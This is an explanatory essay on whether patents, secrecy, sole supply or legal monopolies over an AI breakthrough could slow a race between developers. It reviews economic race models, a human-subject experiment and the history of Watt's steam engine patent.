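# Can exclusive control of a breakthrough slow an AI race, and should it?

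## What exclusive control is and how it could slow a race

Exclusive control of a technology is the power of one company, government or coalition to decide who may use a method, an input or a product. Inventors have wanted this power for centuries because it is profitable, and economists and lawyers have argued for almost as long about whether it holds back progress, which they mostly considered bad. But people who fear that developers are building powerful artificial intelligence (AI) faster than anyone can make it safe would welcome some delay, so they might consider a monopoly that slows progress worth having.

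Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes AI models much more capable at the same cost. If every competitor learns the method, each will hurry to use it, and a company that pauses for three months of safety tests will fall three months behind. If only the developer can use the method, it can pause for tests without losing its place. This would be safer only if the developer can keep others from using the method and then wants to slow down, and if its rivals don't reach the same capability another way.

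A race here means a contest in which being first is so valuable that developers give up caution for speed. The patent races of economic theory are less dangerous. Several firms try to make the same invention, the first to finish gets the patent, and the harm is mostly the money the losers spent. The prize is larger when the invention is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. Whoever controls such a technology also has some control over the future inventions that depend on it.

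As of December 2026, nobody has exclusive control of the AI frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, Meta and xAI compete with them, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) estimated that followers like these were about six months behind in early 2026. They expected this pattern to last because each gain at the frontier takes far more computing than the one before, while better algorithms keep reducing the cost of catching up.

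### Four means of exclusion

A patent is a right, granted by a state, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application. In exchange, the applicant must publish the technical information, and anyone may use the invention once the patent expires, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Until then, the holder can stop even people who made the same invention on their own. A patent can also cover much more than the inventor built. Kitch's *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* describes how Chester Carlson patented the process behind the photocopier when he could make only poor copies with it, and his claim still covered the far better machines that later engineers built. Lawyers call such a patent a blocking patent, because others cannot use their own improvements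 without the holder's permission.

Patents can fail to give exclusive control in several ways. Courts can narrow them. Samuel Morse claimed every use of electromagnetism to print characters at a distance, but the US Supreme Court rejected the claim because he had described only his own telegraph. Merges and Nelson describe this case in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope*, along with that of George Selden, whose patent on a car with a light petrol engine threatened the American motor industry until 1911, when an appeal court limited it to the type of engine he had used. Rivals can also reach the same result by a method the patent does not cover. And a patent applies only in the country that grants it. Calvin and Leung (2020) point out in *Who owns artificial intelligence?* that a company must apply separately in each country and cannot use a patent from one to sue over infringement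 in another. For a dangerous AI method, this is probably the worst defect of any of the four means of control, because the holder has disclosed the method to people in every country where it has no patent.

Secrecy, by contrast, requires no publication or registration, and its protection has no time limit. But the protection ends when the secret gets out, and WIPO stresses in its guide to the subject that the owner has no claim against someone who works out the same thing independently. The owner also can't stop a rival who learns the method by taking the product apart. Leaks are hard to prevent even when everyone is honest. Arrow (1962) observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that any productive use of information reveals part of it, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs. One advantage of secrecy is that it also covers failures, so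 rivals may spend months on experiments that the holder already knows won't work.

Sole supply means that only one firm makes a chip, machine or material that everybody needs. By refusing to sell, the firm can block every method that depends on that input, including methods it doesn't know about. This lasts until a second source appears, and customers have good reason to pay for one. Google, for example, designed its own AI processors, which Goldstein and Salib describe as a challenge to the near-monopoly of the chip company Nvidia. Buyers can also stockpile the input or learn to manage with less of it.

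A legal monopoly does not require an invention. The state reserves an activity for one body and punishes anyone else who attempts it, as the United States did with much of atomic energy in 1946. Within the country, this is the strongest of the four forms of exclusive control, because the law can forbid independent work that the holder of a secret would have to tolerate. It lasts until the legislature changes the law, and foreign laboratories can ignore it.

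### Why a sole holder might slow down, and why it might not

A holder with no rival to beat can take its time, and it also has existing profit to lose by moving on. Arrow formalized the second point. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making each unit of a product from *c* to *c′*. A secure monopolist already earns a profit *P* with the old method and would earn *P′* with the new one, so it gains only *P′ − P* from the invention. An outside inventor who licenses the method to a competitive industry has no old profit to give up. If the cost falls far enough, that inventor collects all of *P′*. If it falls less, competition from the old method caps the royalty at *c − c′* per unit, but a competitive industry sells more units than a monopolist would, so the inventor still gains more than the monopolist.

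In an invented example, buyers want 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist sells 20 units at 80 and earns 400. A method that cut the cost to 10 would raise its profit to 2,025, a gain of 1,625, while the outsider would gain the full 2,025. A smaller improvement, to a cost of 50, would be worth 225 to the monopolist and 400 to the outsider. The monopolist gains less because its new profit partly replaces its old one. The economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect, as Gilbert (2006) recounts in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*.

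Arrow's result applies to fewer situations than people sometimes suppose. It assumes that nobody except the monopolist can enter the market or invent. Arrow said that a temporary lead, which leaves newcomers free to enter with their own innovations, is closer to competition than to monopoly. His result therefore doesn't cover an AI developer with one secret method and several capable rivals. His proof also concerns cheaper ways of making the same product, whereas a more capable model is in large part a new product. Gilbert notes that a monopolist can sometimes earn more from a new product than a newcomer could, by selling the old and new versions to different customers.

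Fear of entrants can instead lead a monopolist to spend more on research. Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that if the next patent will go to whoever spends most on research, a monopolist may outspend any challenger, because it is defending a whole monopoly while the challenger can hope only for a share of a contested market. Jennifer Reinganum replied a year later with a model in which research spending raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it. If the invention is big enough that the old technology no longer restrains its price, the monopolist in her model spends less than the challenger, for Arrow's reason. But where the old technology remains a close substitute for the new, Gilbert reports plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the rate of a potential entrant.

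Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1930s and 1940s that large firms give research a steadier base than perfect competition does. Goldstein and Salib apply a version of this argument to AI. They argue that some market power lets a company recover what it spends on innovation, so regulation that removes that power could slow the industry. If they are right, giving a developer more market power could speed the industry up. Gilbert's reading of the evidence gives this moderate support at best. Large firms seem to profit more from improvements to their own production processes, but for new products he found little sign that monopoly helps and some sign that competition does.

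Kitch, a law professor writing in 1977, made the best-known case for putting a whole line of research under one owner. He compared patents to mining claims in the American West, where a prospector who found a trace of ore could register a plot before knowing whether it would pay, and then had the sole right to dig. An early, broad patent gives its holder similar control over what Kitch called a prospect, a known technological possibility that nobody has developed yet. Without an owner, firms search in secret, so one firm may repeat work that another has already tried and abandoned. A patent holder can coordinate the search, because others are unlikely to invest much in improving the invention without first making a deal with the holder, who can then divide up the work and see that the firms share what they learn. Kitch favored this because he thought it would get more technology out of the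 same resources, not for safety reasons, but an owner who can decide who works on what could in principle also delay some of the work.

Merges and Nelson, a lawyer and an economist, answered him in 1990 that owners do not behave like this. They argued that a firm that feels secure tends to make little effort until an outside threat appears, and that a firm that is good at one part of a prospect has trouble seeing the promise of the others. Since nobody knows in advance which improvements will work, the only way to find out is to let many people try. Licensing could bring in other people, but it is slow and expensive to negotiate, and in their research they had "not found a single case" of a broad patent holder who used tailored licences to coordinate other people's research effectively. They objected to strong control in fields where each advance builds on earlier ones, such as cars, aircraft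 and computers, but not everywhere. A patent on a safety razor, for example, blocks very little because few other inventions build on the razor.

Merges and Nelson openly assume that in invention "faster is better". Anyone who doubts this about AI can accept their evidence that broad control slows a field and treat it as a reason to favor such control. But if Merges and Nelson are right, the
slowing comes from inattention and lawsuits, which don't make a technology safer, and not from an owner steering the field's development, as Kitch hoped.

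### Slower for whom?

People who say that a monopoly "slowed progress" may mean any of three things. The whole field may slow, so that the world's best system improves less each year. Only the followers may slow, so that the leader advances as fast as before but its lead time, the period before a rival matches it, grows. Or there may be displacement, where effort moves to another country, method or developer because one route has closed. Kitch explained displacement by noting that a patent gives rivals a reason to develop a substitute, even a technically worse one, if it costs them less than the royalty. He regarded that as waste and hoped the patent holder would pay them to stop.

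These differences matter a lot for AI safety. If the whole field slows, everyone has longer to prepare. A longer lead helps only if the leader uses some of it to work more cautiously. Displacement may leave the world worse off than open competition would if it moves the work to people who are less careful or whom nobody can inspect.

Even if exclusive control does delay the race, the benefit depends on how developers use the time. They can test their models, study how the models fail and build better controls, or they can sell more of the current product and prepare a larger successor. Secrecy makes it harder to check which they are doing, and it shuts out independent researchers who might have found a flaw in the method.

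### The missing comparison

To judge whether a patent slowed a technology, historians have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the patent. They can't observe the second case, so they have to find a substitute for it.

Merges and Nelson compare electric lamps, which a broad patent covered, with two neighbouring products that had no such patent, arc lights and dynamos (the generators that supplied the current). In 1891 an American court upheld Thomas Edison's patent on the carbon-filament lamp, and his company quickly obtained court orders that shut down a number of competitors. Its market share rose from 40 to 75 percent. Twenty-six new firms entered the industry in 1892 but only eight in 1894, the last year of the patent, and lamp prices fell more slowly than before. In England, where Edison's company had an even firmer hold, filament improvement almost stopped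 between 1886 and 1893, according to the historian Arthur Bright. Efforts to control arc lights and dynamos with a single broad patent had failed in court. Competition to improve dynamos was intense, and at one point nearly fifty firms made arc-lighting equipment.

This is about as good as such evidence gets, but it is still open to doubt. Arc lights and dynamos were different machines and may have had more room for improvement. Edison had turned to other problems. A financial panic hit the United States in 1893, between the two counts of new firms. Bright also dates the damage to the "patent struggle" of 1885 to 1894, most of which came before Edison's company had won, so the fight for control may have done more harm than the control itself. Merges and Nelson concede that they looked at only a few cases, which might not be representative. Gilbert warns that market structure and innovation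 affect each other, and a field where progress has already stalled may end up with one dominant firm because nobody else sees much reason to enter.

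## What models of the AI race predict when there are fewer developers

In a mathematical model, an economist can change the number of developers and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible with historical cases. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions, and for AI most of those are guesses. The models can still show which guesses the case for exclusive control depends on.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the usual starting point. Each team in the model has a fixed capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the amount it gave up is the probability that the technology works without a disaster. In an invented example, a team with a capability of 0.9 faces a rival with 0.6. The leader can give up just under 0.3 and still win if the rival gives up nothing,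 which leaves about a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the rival had 0.85, the leader could give up only just under 0.05, and the chance of disaster would be about 95 percent. A team that is far ahead can be more cautious and still win, which is the basic argument for exclusive control.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that when rivalry between teams is strong enough, the danger rises as they learn more about one another's capabilities. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace this result to two extreme assumptions, that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. If luck also affects who wins in their model, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less. If the losers' systems can also do harm,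 the race becomes more dangerous, partly because teams that are behind take more safety risks than leaders do. Exclusive control of a single method would leave this danger in place, since followers would go on building systems by other methods.

### More firms and more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

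They also find a critical number of firms below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's three authors teach, Dziuda explained that firms do this because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

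Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI would be worth 100 to the winner, that a catastrophe would be worth −100 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and losing is worth −60. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each firm would rather build it first.

The same example suggests why a cautious public project could help, even though it adds a competitor. If the likely winner were a public project with only a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, losing would be worth −10 to a private firm, and the firm would rather lose than win recklessly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project can improve welfare in some environments, because it may win safely and because private firms become more cautious in response.

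In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Dziuda said that when there are few firms, more resources may let them pursue safety as well as capability. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make catastrophe more likely. A plausible reason is that firms care about when AGI arrives. If AGI is worth having and is coming soon anyway, a firm has little to gain from speeding it up and can put more into safety. If AGI is expected to do harm, a firm may hold back to delay that harm, but once every firm has enough resources to bring AGI close, holding back would barely delay it. If this is right, restricting chips could raise the risk in an industry that has already shrunk to a few firms.

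### How long a racing lab will wait

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to use for research that makes models more capable.

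Danger comes partly from having a powerful model in use and partly from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay helps only because it gives safety researchers time to learn. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to the danger, and in Gan's scenario neither racing labs nor a joint authority would choose it.

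Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up, so 1 percent a month for a year makes a total of 12 percent, which means a probability of about 11 percent. Racing labs accept another month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where

- V is the total hazard that a month's delay by every lab would remove;
- N is the number of labs;
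- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later;
- κ (kappa) is how strongly the contest rewards a head start, with each month of lead multiplying a lab's odds against a given rival by e^κ;
- π is the commercial prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If the winner gets a prize Π and every lab also keeps a stake B as long as there is no catastrophe, π = Π/(Π + NB).

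The right-hand side, which Gan calls the hurdle, comes from the choice facing one lab that considers waiting a month while the others don't. Its own models account for one Nth of the industry's danger, so waiting removes a hazard of only V/N. The lab loses r by arriving later. When the labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning the prize, and a month's delay also lowers that chance by about κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the lab's total expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. So the lab waits if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

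Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 7.5 percent, and the prize at three times each lab's other stake, so π is 3/(3 + N), where N is the number of labs. With three labs, π is 0.5 and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

| Labs | π | Nr (%) | κ(N − 1)π (%) | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
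|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (limiting case) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| Two | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 0.43 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule binds every lab to the single research share that maximizes their combined earnings. Gan's model assumes at least two labs, so the one-lab hurdle is an extrapolation from setting N to 1 in the formula. It equals the common rule's hurdle because a lone lab has no rival to take the prize from and bears all the danger it adds. By the same logic, a lone lab would also take about 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

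Most of the improvement comes when the last rival leaves. Going from three labs to two lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to 5.0 percent and still leaves a catastrophe more likely than not, whereas going from two to one lowers the hurdle to 0.25 percent. A patent or secret that leaves even one capable competitor in the race would therefore help much less than complete control would.

The figures in the table assume that, for any given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. Gan also tries a version in which every additional lab adds its own danger. In that version, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises at every step from one lab to five.

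Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured κ. Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research, and set κ to the contest strength that would make them do so. The model therefore can't show that labs race this hard.

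The results depend heavily on the assumed level of danger. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Three racing labs then need a month of delay to remove a hazard of only 1.7 percent. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario.

The contest also explains less of that gain. Labs race too fast for two reasons in this model: they compete for the prize, and each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. At the 75 percent level, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if the ignored danger is removed first, for an average of 65 percent. At the 25 percent level, the corresponding figures are 69 and 20 percent, for an average of 44 percent, so the ignored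 danger is the larger cause on average. A policy that only shrank the prize would leave the ignored danger in place, while a sole developer would remove both causes.

A leader who slows down alone achieves little. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. A voluntary agreement has the same weakness if, like the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm that credibly commits to caution, because they expect its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on the prize. When a lab slows slightly, its rivals slow as well if Π/B is greater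 than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. In the main scenario, the two are equal.

Most forms of exclusive control would not provide 69 months either. Gan calculates that if the common rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. Goldstein and Salib estimated a six-month lead at the AI frontier in early 2026. A developer with that lead could delay by less than a year before its rivals caught up.

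### Racing for a monopoly and holding one

The results so far assume that somebody already has a monopoly. Before anyone has one, the monopoly is the prize, and in Gan's model a larger prize makes labs race harder. If the prize equals each lab's other stake, three labs spend 8.4 percent of their compute on research and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If the prize is nine times that stake, they spend 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. The hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.75 = 12 percent a month, higher than for four labs competing for the original prize.

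Gan doesn't apply this to patents, but the same reasoning suggests that the promise of a patent covering every use of a powerful training method could speed up the race to discover it, because the patent would be a very large prize. This could happen even if the winner then slowed down. Governments announce patent rewards in advance because they want people to hurry. For safety, it would be better if nobody expected exclusive control until somebody had it. A government might manage this once with an unexpected order, but it probably couldn't do so again.

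Older research on patent races supports this inference when the race is close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites Glenn Loury's 1979 model among the classic work showing that competition can speed up innovation and make firms move early to secure an advantage. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent also spends more because the prize is large, outspending its challengers to keep a whole monopoly. But in Christopher Harris and John Vickers's patent-race models from the 1980s, laggards become discouraged when they see how far behind they are. In a lopsided race, then, the promise of a monopoly may speed up only the leader.

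In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, each of which advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Every advance earns money but might set off a disaster that ends both firms' profits. They prove that when each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, the frontier goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no farther than it would be taken by a firm that keeps wrongly assuming its rival is about to stop.

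The value of exclusive control depends a great deal on how much a market rewards being ahead. In one example, firms divide a market, and the formulas give a stopping point measured in units of time spent racing. If the division doesn't depend on who is ahead, the stopping point is 1.0 for both a monopolist and two rivals. If being ahead wins a larger share, then at a moderate setting the monopolist stops at about 1.9 and two rivals may go on to 3.5. In another example, where firms compete by cutting costs, the limits are 0.51 for a monopolist and 0.59 for two rivals, so a monopoly would make hardly any difference.

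Gan's second result that weakens the case for exclusive control is that complete openness works as well as a common rule. If every lab publishes every capability finding immediately, all labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. A lab that slows its research then delays everyone and makes everyone safer in the same proportion, so it compares V with r, just as a lone developer would. On this account, the dangerous arrangement lies between a lone developer and complete openness, where a few labs each keep their own secrets.

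Gan lists several ways in which real openness falls short: a lab that publishes late keeps a head start, private research brings back the reason to hurry, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also counts only developers' loss of control as a catastrophe. It leaves out deliberate misuse, the risk of which is perhaps the most common argument against publishing dangerous methods. Still, the result undermines the assumption that keeping a method secret must be safer than publishing it. When a method gives its discoverer a decisive lead, developers have that prize to race for only if the discoverer can keep the method secret.

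How much a monopolist would invest in safety is also uncertain. Gan's model fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute, so a lone lab can't reduce that share. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, lets companies choose how much to invest, in a market where one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit, so removing competitors can weaken the incentive to invest. The sole supplier may spend too little, because its customers don't pay it for the full benefit. Tsoy studies everyday failures like bad advice and toxic language but excludes catastrophes, so the results may not apply to catastrophic risks.

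### Restraint between two firms

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two selfish firms can sometimes restrain each other, so the alternative to a monopoly is not always an all-out race. If it were, a monopoly would look good in most of these models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, and it grows with the gap. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean advancing no faster than safety does.

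In one of their illustrations, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5 in profit growth. When the hazard, averaged in a certain way over the race, is below 0.5, the firms race because avoiding it isn't worth the lost growth, even if both slow down. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 2 × 0.5 = 1 in profit growth. When the hazard is above 1, a firm would rather slow down even then, so permanent racing isn't stable. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will do it only if it expects the other to. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows briefly while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than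 the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once, so the race continues.

Under the same equations, a monopolist's progress would raise its profit at a rate of 2, with no rival's progress to subtract. If the hazard were constant, the monopolist would therefore race whenever the hazard was below 1. At hazards between 0.5 and 1, two firms that trusted each other would be more careful than a monopolist. This is an inference, and it assumes that a monopolist's profit would grow with capability as fast as a competitor's. That assumption may well be wrong.

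Fudenberg and Koh's result conflicts with the one-lab case of Gan's formula because the two models make different assumptions about what a lab gains by moving faster. Gan's lone lab gets the same reward whenever it finishes, so it has no reason to hurry except impatience. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every advance brings in more money. Arrow's replacement effect also concerns the gain from an advance, since a monopolist that already earns a lot from its current product gains less from a better one. Whether a sole developer of AI would slow down probably depends more on the size of this gain than on anything else in the models, and nobody has good evidence about its size for AI.

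Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their newest models for a fixed time before release. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build up a lead before its rival notices. If safety advances at half of top speed and the delay is six months, that lead would equal three months of racing. In the middle range of danger, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from letting an outside evaluator track their internal models.

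*Racing to Ruin* describes a harsher case. If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop can have the same effect. So a company that keeps a method secret may make the rest of the race worse, because its rivals can no longer see whether it is holding back.

### An experiment with people

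Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone farthest won 100 points, and the two split the prize if they tied.

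Players who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For players who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on their group.

The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60 percent, and a separate test of risk appetite didn't predict their choices.

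In later, exploratory analyses, the clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. It barely passed the usual test of significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and failed it in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the pattern reversed, and players who were farther ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

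This gives some support to the idea that one developer's haste spreads to others. It can't show what a lone developer would do, because every participant always had exactly one rival. Participants also put only themselves at risk, whereas much of the danger in the models comes from harm a developer does to everybody else.

### Foreign rivals and outside losses

None of the models of firms above deals properly with a rival in another country, beyond the reach of patents and domestic rules. Gan leaves foreign labs out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as a contest in which the winner gains decisive power over the loser. A catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it cancels out when each side compares moving first with moving second, leaving only the fear of losing. A model from RAND, a policy research organisation, similarly suggests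 that the incentives in international competition will continue to favour acceleration. A national monopoly would not change these incentives. If a foreign rival faced the same contest as Gan's labs, there would still be two developers, one domestic and one foreign, and the hurdle would be 5.0 percent a month, not 0.25.

Leads also change during a real race. The labs in Gan's model choose a research share at the start and keep it, so they can't react to falling behind. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do react, but there are only two of them, and no newcomer enters with a different method.

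The models include little besides the firms' own losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that causes a disaster loses its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they also cared about harm to society. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' combined earnings and leaves out customers' gains from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs. A sole developer that waited 69 months would be protecting its own business, and even that wait might be too short if a catastrophe would harm the public far more than the company.

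## Watt's steam engine patent, 1769–1800

James Watt and his business partner controlled the most important improvement to the steam engine for thirty-one years, and historians still disagree about whether they held the technology back. The case is relevant to safety as well as speed, because the high-pressure engine that came next was smaller and more versatile but also more likely to kill people nearby.

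### The condenser and its price

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the vacuum. Every stroke cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it, which used a great deal of coal. While repairing a small Newcomen engine in late 1764, Watt thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel connected to the cylinder. This separate condenser could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

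Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, gives a duty of 7 to 10 million for the best Newcomen engines, 18 million for Watt's first pumping engines and 26 million for his mature design. Saving coal mattered little at a coal mine, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to bring coal from Wales by sea, so they became Watt's first important market.

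Watt got his patent in January 1769. It would have expired in 1783, after the normal fourteen years, but in 1775 he and his partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, persuaded Parliament to extend it to 1800. In Cornwall they made their profit from royalties. A mine paid for the parts and construction, then owed Boulton and Watt a third of what it saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. For example, a hypothetical mine that would have burned £3,000 worth of coal a year with a Newcomen engine, at a duty of 9 million foot-pounds per bushel, would burn £1,500 worth with a Watt engine at 18 million and owe £500.

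The mine owners liked these terms at first but came to hate them, partly because the charges were highest in winter, when the mines had the most water to pump and produced the least ore. By the 1790s, Cornish miners saw the partners as "grasping monopolists", according to *High Pressure, Part 2* (2022), a history of early steam railways. Some mines hired local engineers to build engines with condensers and challenged the patent's validity. The judges upheld it in 1799 after a long dispute. *The British Patent System during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852* (Bottomley, 2016) recounts that even Lord Kenyon, who thought patents often led to "great oppression" of "inferior mechanics", found for Watt.

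Jonathan Hornblower, the best-known of the local engineers, patented a "compound" engine in 1781. Steam pushed a piston in one cylinder and then expanded in a second cylinder to push another, so the same steam did work twice. The engine also had a separate condenser, which was the basis for Boulton and Watt's claim against it.

### The case that the patent caused a delay

The economists Boldrin and Levine argue in *James Watt*, an excerpt from their 2008 book against patents and copyright, that Watt stayed ahead mainly through the courts. In an earlier draft of the chapter, *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly*, they stated that his legal efforts "set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two". In the 2008 text they only ask whether this happened, but they estimate in a note that the patent delayed the high-pressure engine, and economic development with it, by about 16 years.

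Boldrin and Levine's first piece of evidence is that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam power a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year afterwards. But any technology that spreads at a steady percentage rate adds more each year than the year before. Their notes put the total at 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and 35,000 in 1800, and their method implies about 165,000 in 1830. The total therefore grew 5.0 percent a year before 1800 and 5.3 percent a year after, so their figures show almost no change in the growth rate when the patent expired.

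Boldrin and Levine's second piece of evidence is the burst of inventions after 1800. Improvements by William Bull, Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf all became available by 1804, and Boldrin and Levine say the three men had developed them earlier but held them back for fear of a lawsuit. Woolf's engine of 1804 revived Hornblower's compound principle, which became one of the main sources of later gains in efficiency. Boldrin and Levine also quote the economist Frederic Scherer, a supporter of patents, who concluded that the partners' refusal to license other engine makers "clearly retarded" improvements.

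Nuvolari, a historian of technology, similarly thinks Watt's patent greatly harmed innovation in steam engines. He considers it a blocking patent, broad enough to cover every engine with a separate condenser and even every engine in which steam pushed the piston.

### The replies

In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), Selgin and Turner replied that the claim of a two-decade delay rests on a distorted summary of the historical record. In the early draft, for instance, Hornblower ends up ruined and in jail, a story the 2008 version leaves out. In *Watt, Again?*, Selgin and Turner judged that the 2008 version still exaggerated the harm.

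Much of the disagreement is about how broad the patent was. *Intellectual Steam* (Langlois, 2010) summarizes Selgin and Turner's view that English law at the time did not allow patents on general ideas. On that reading, Watt owned a particular device, the condenser, and anyone could build a high-pressure engine without one. Langlois found this persuasive. He also cites Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. If the engine was worth so little by then, overcharging for it can't have cost the economy much. But the estimate doesn't include losses from any delay the patent caused to locomotives and steamboats, which is the more serious charge.

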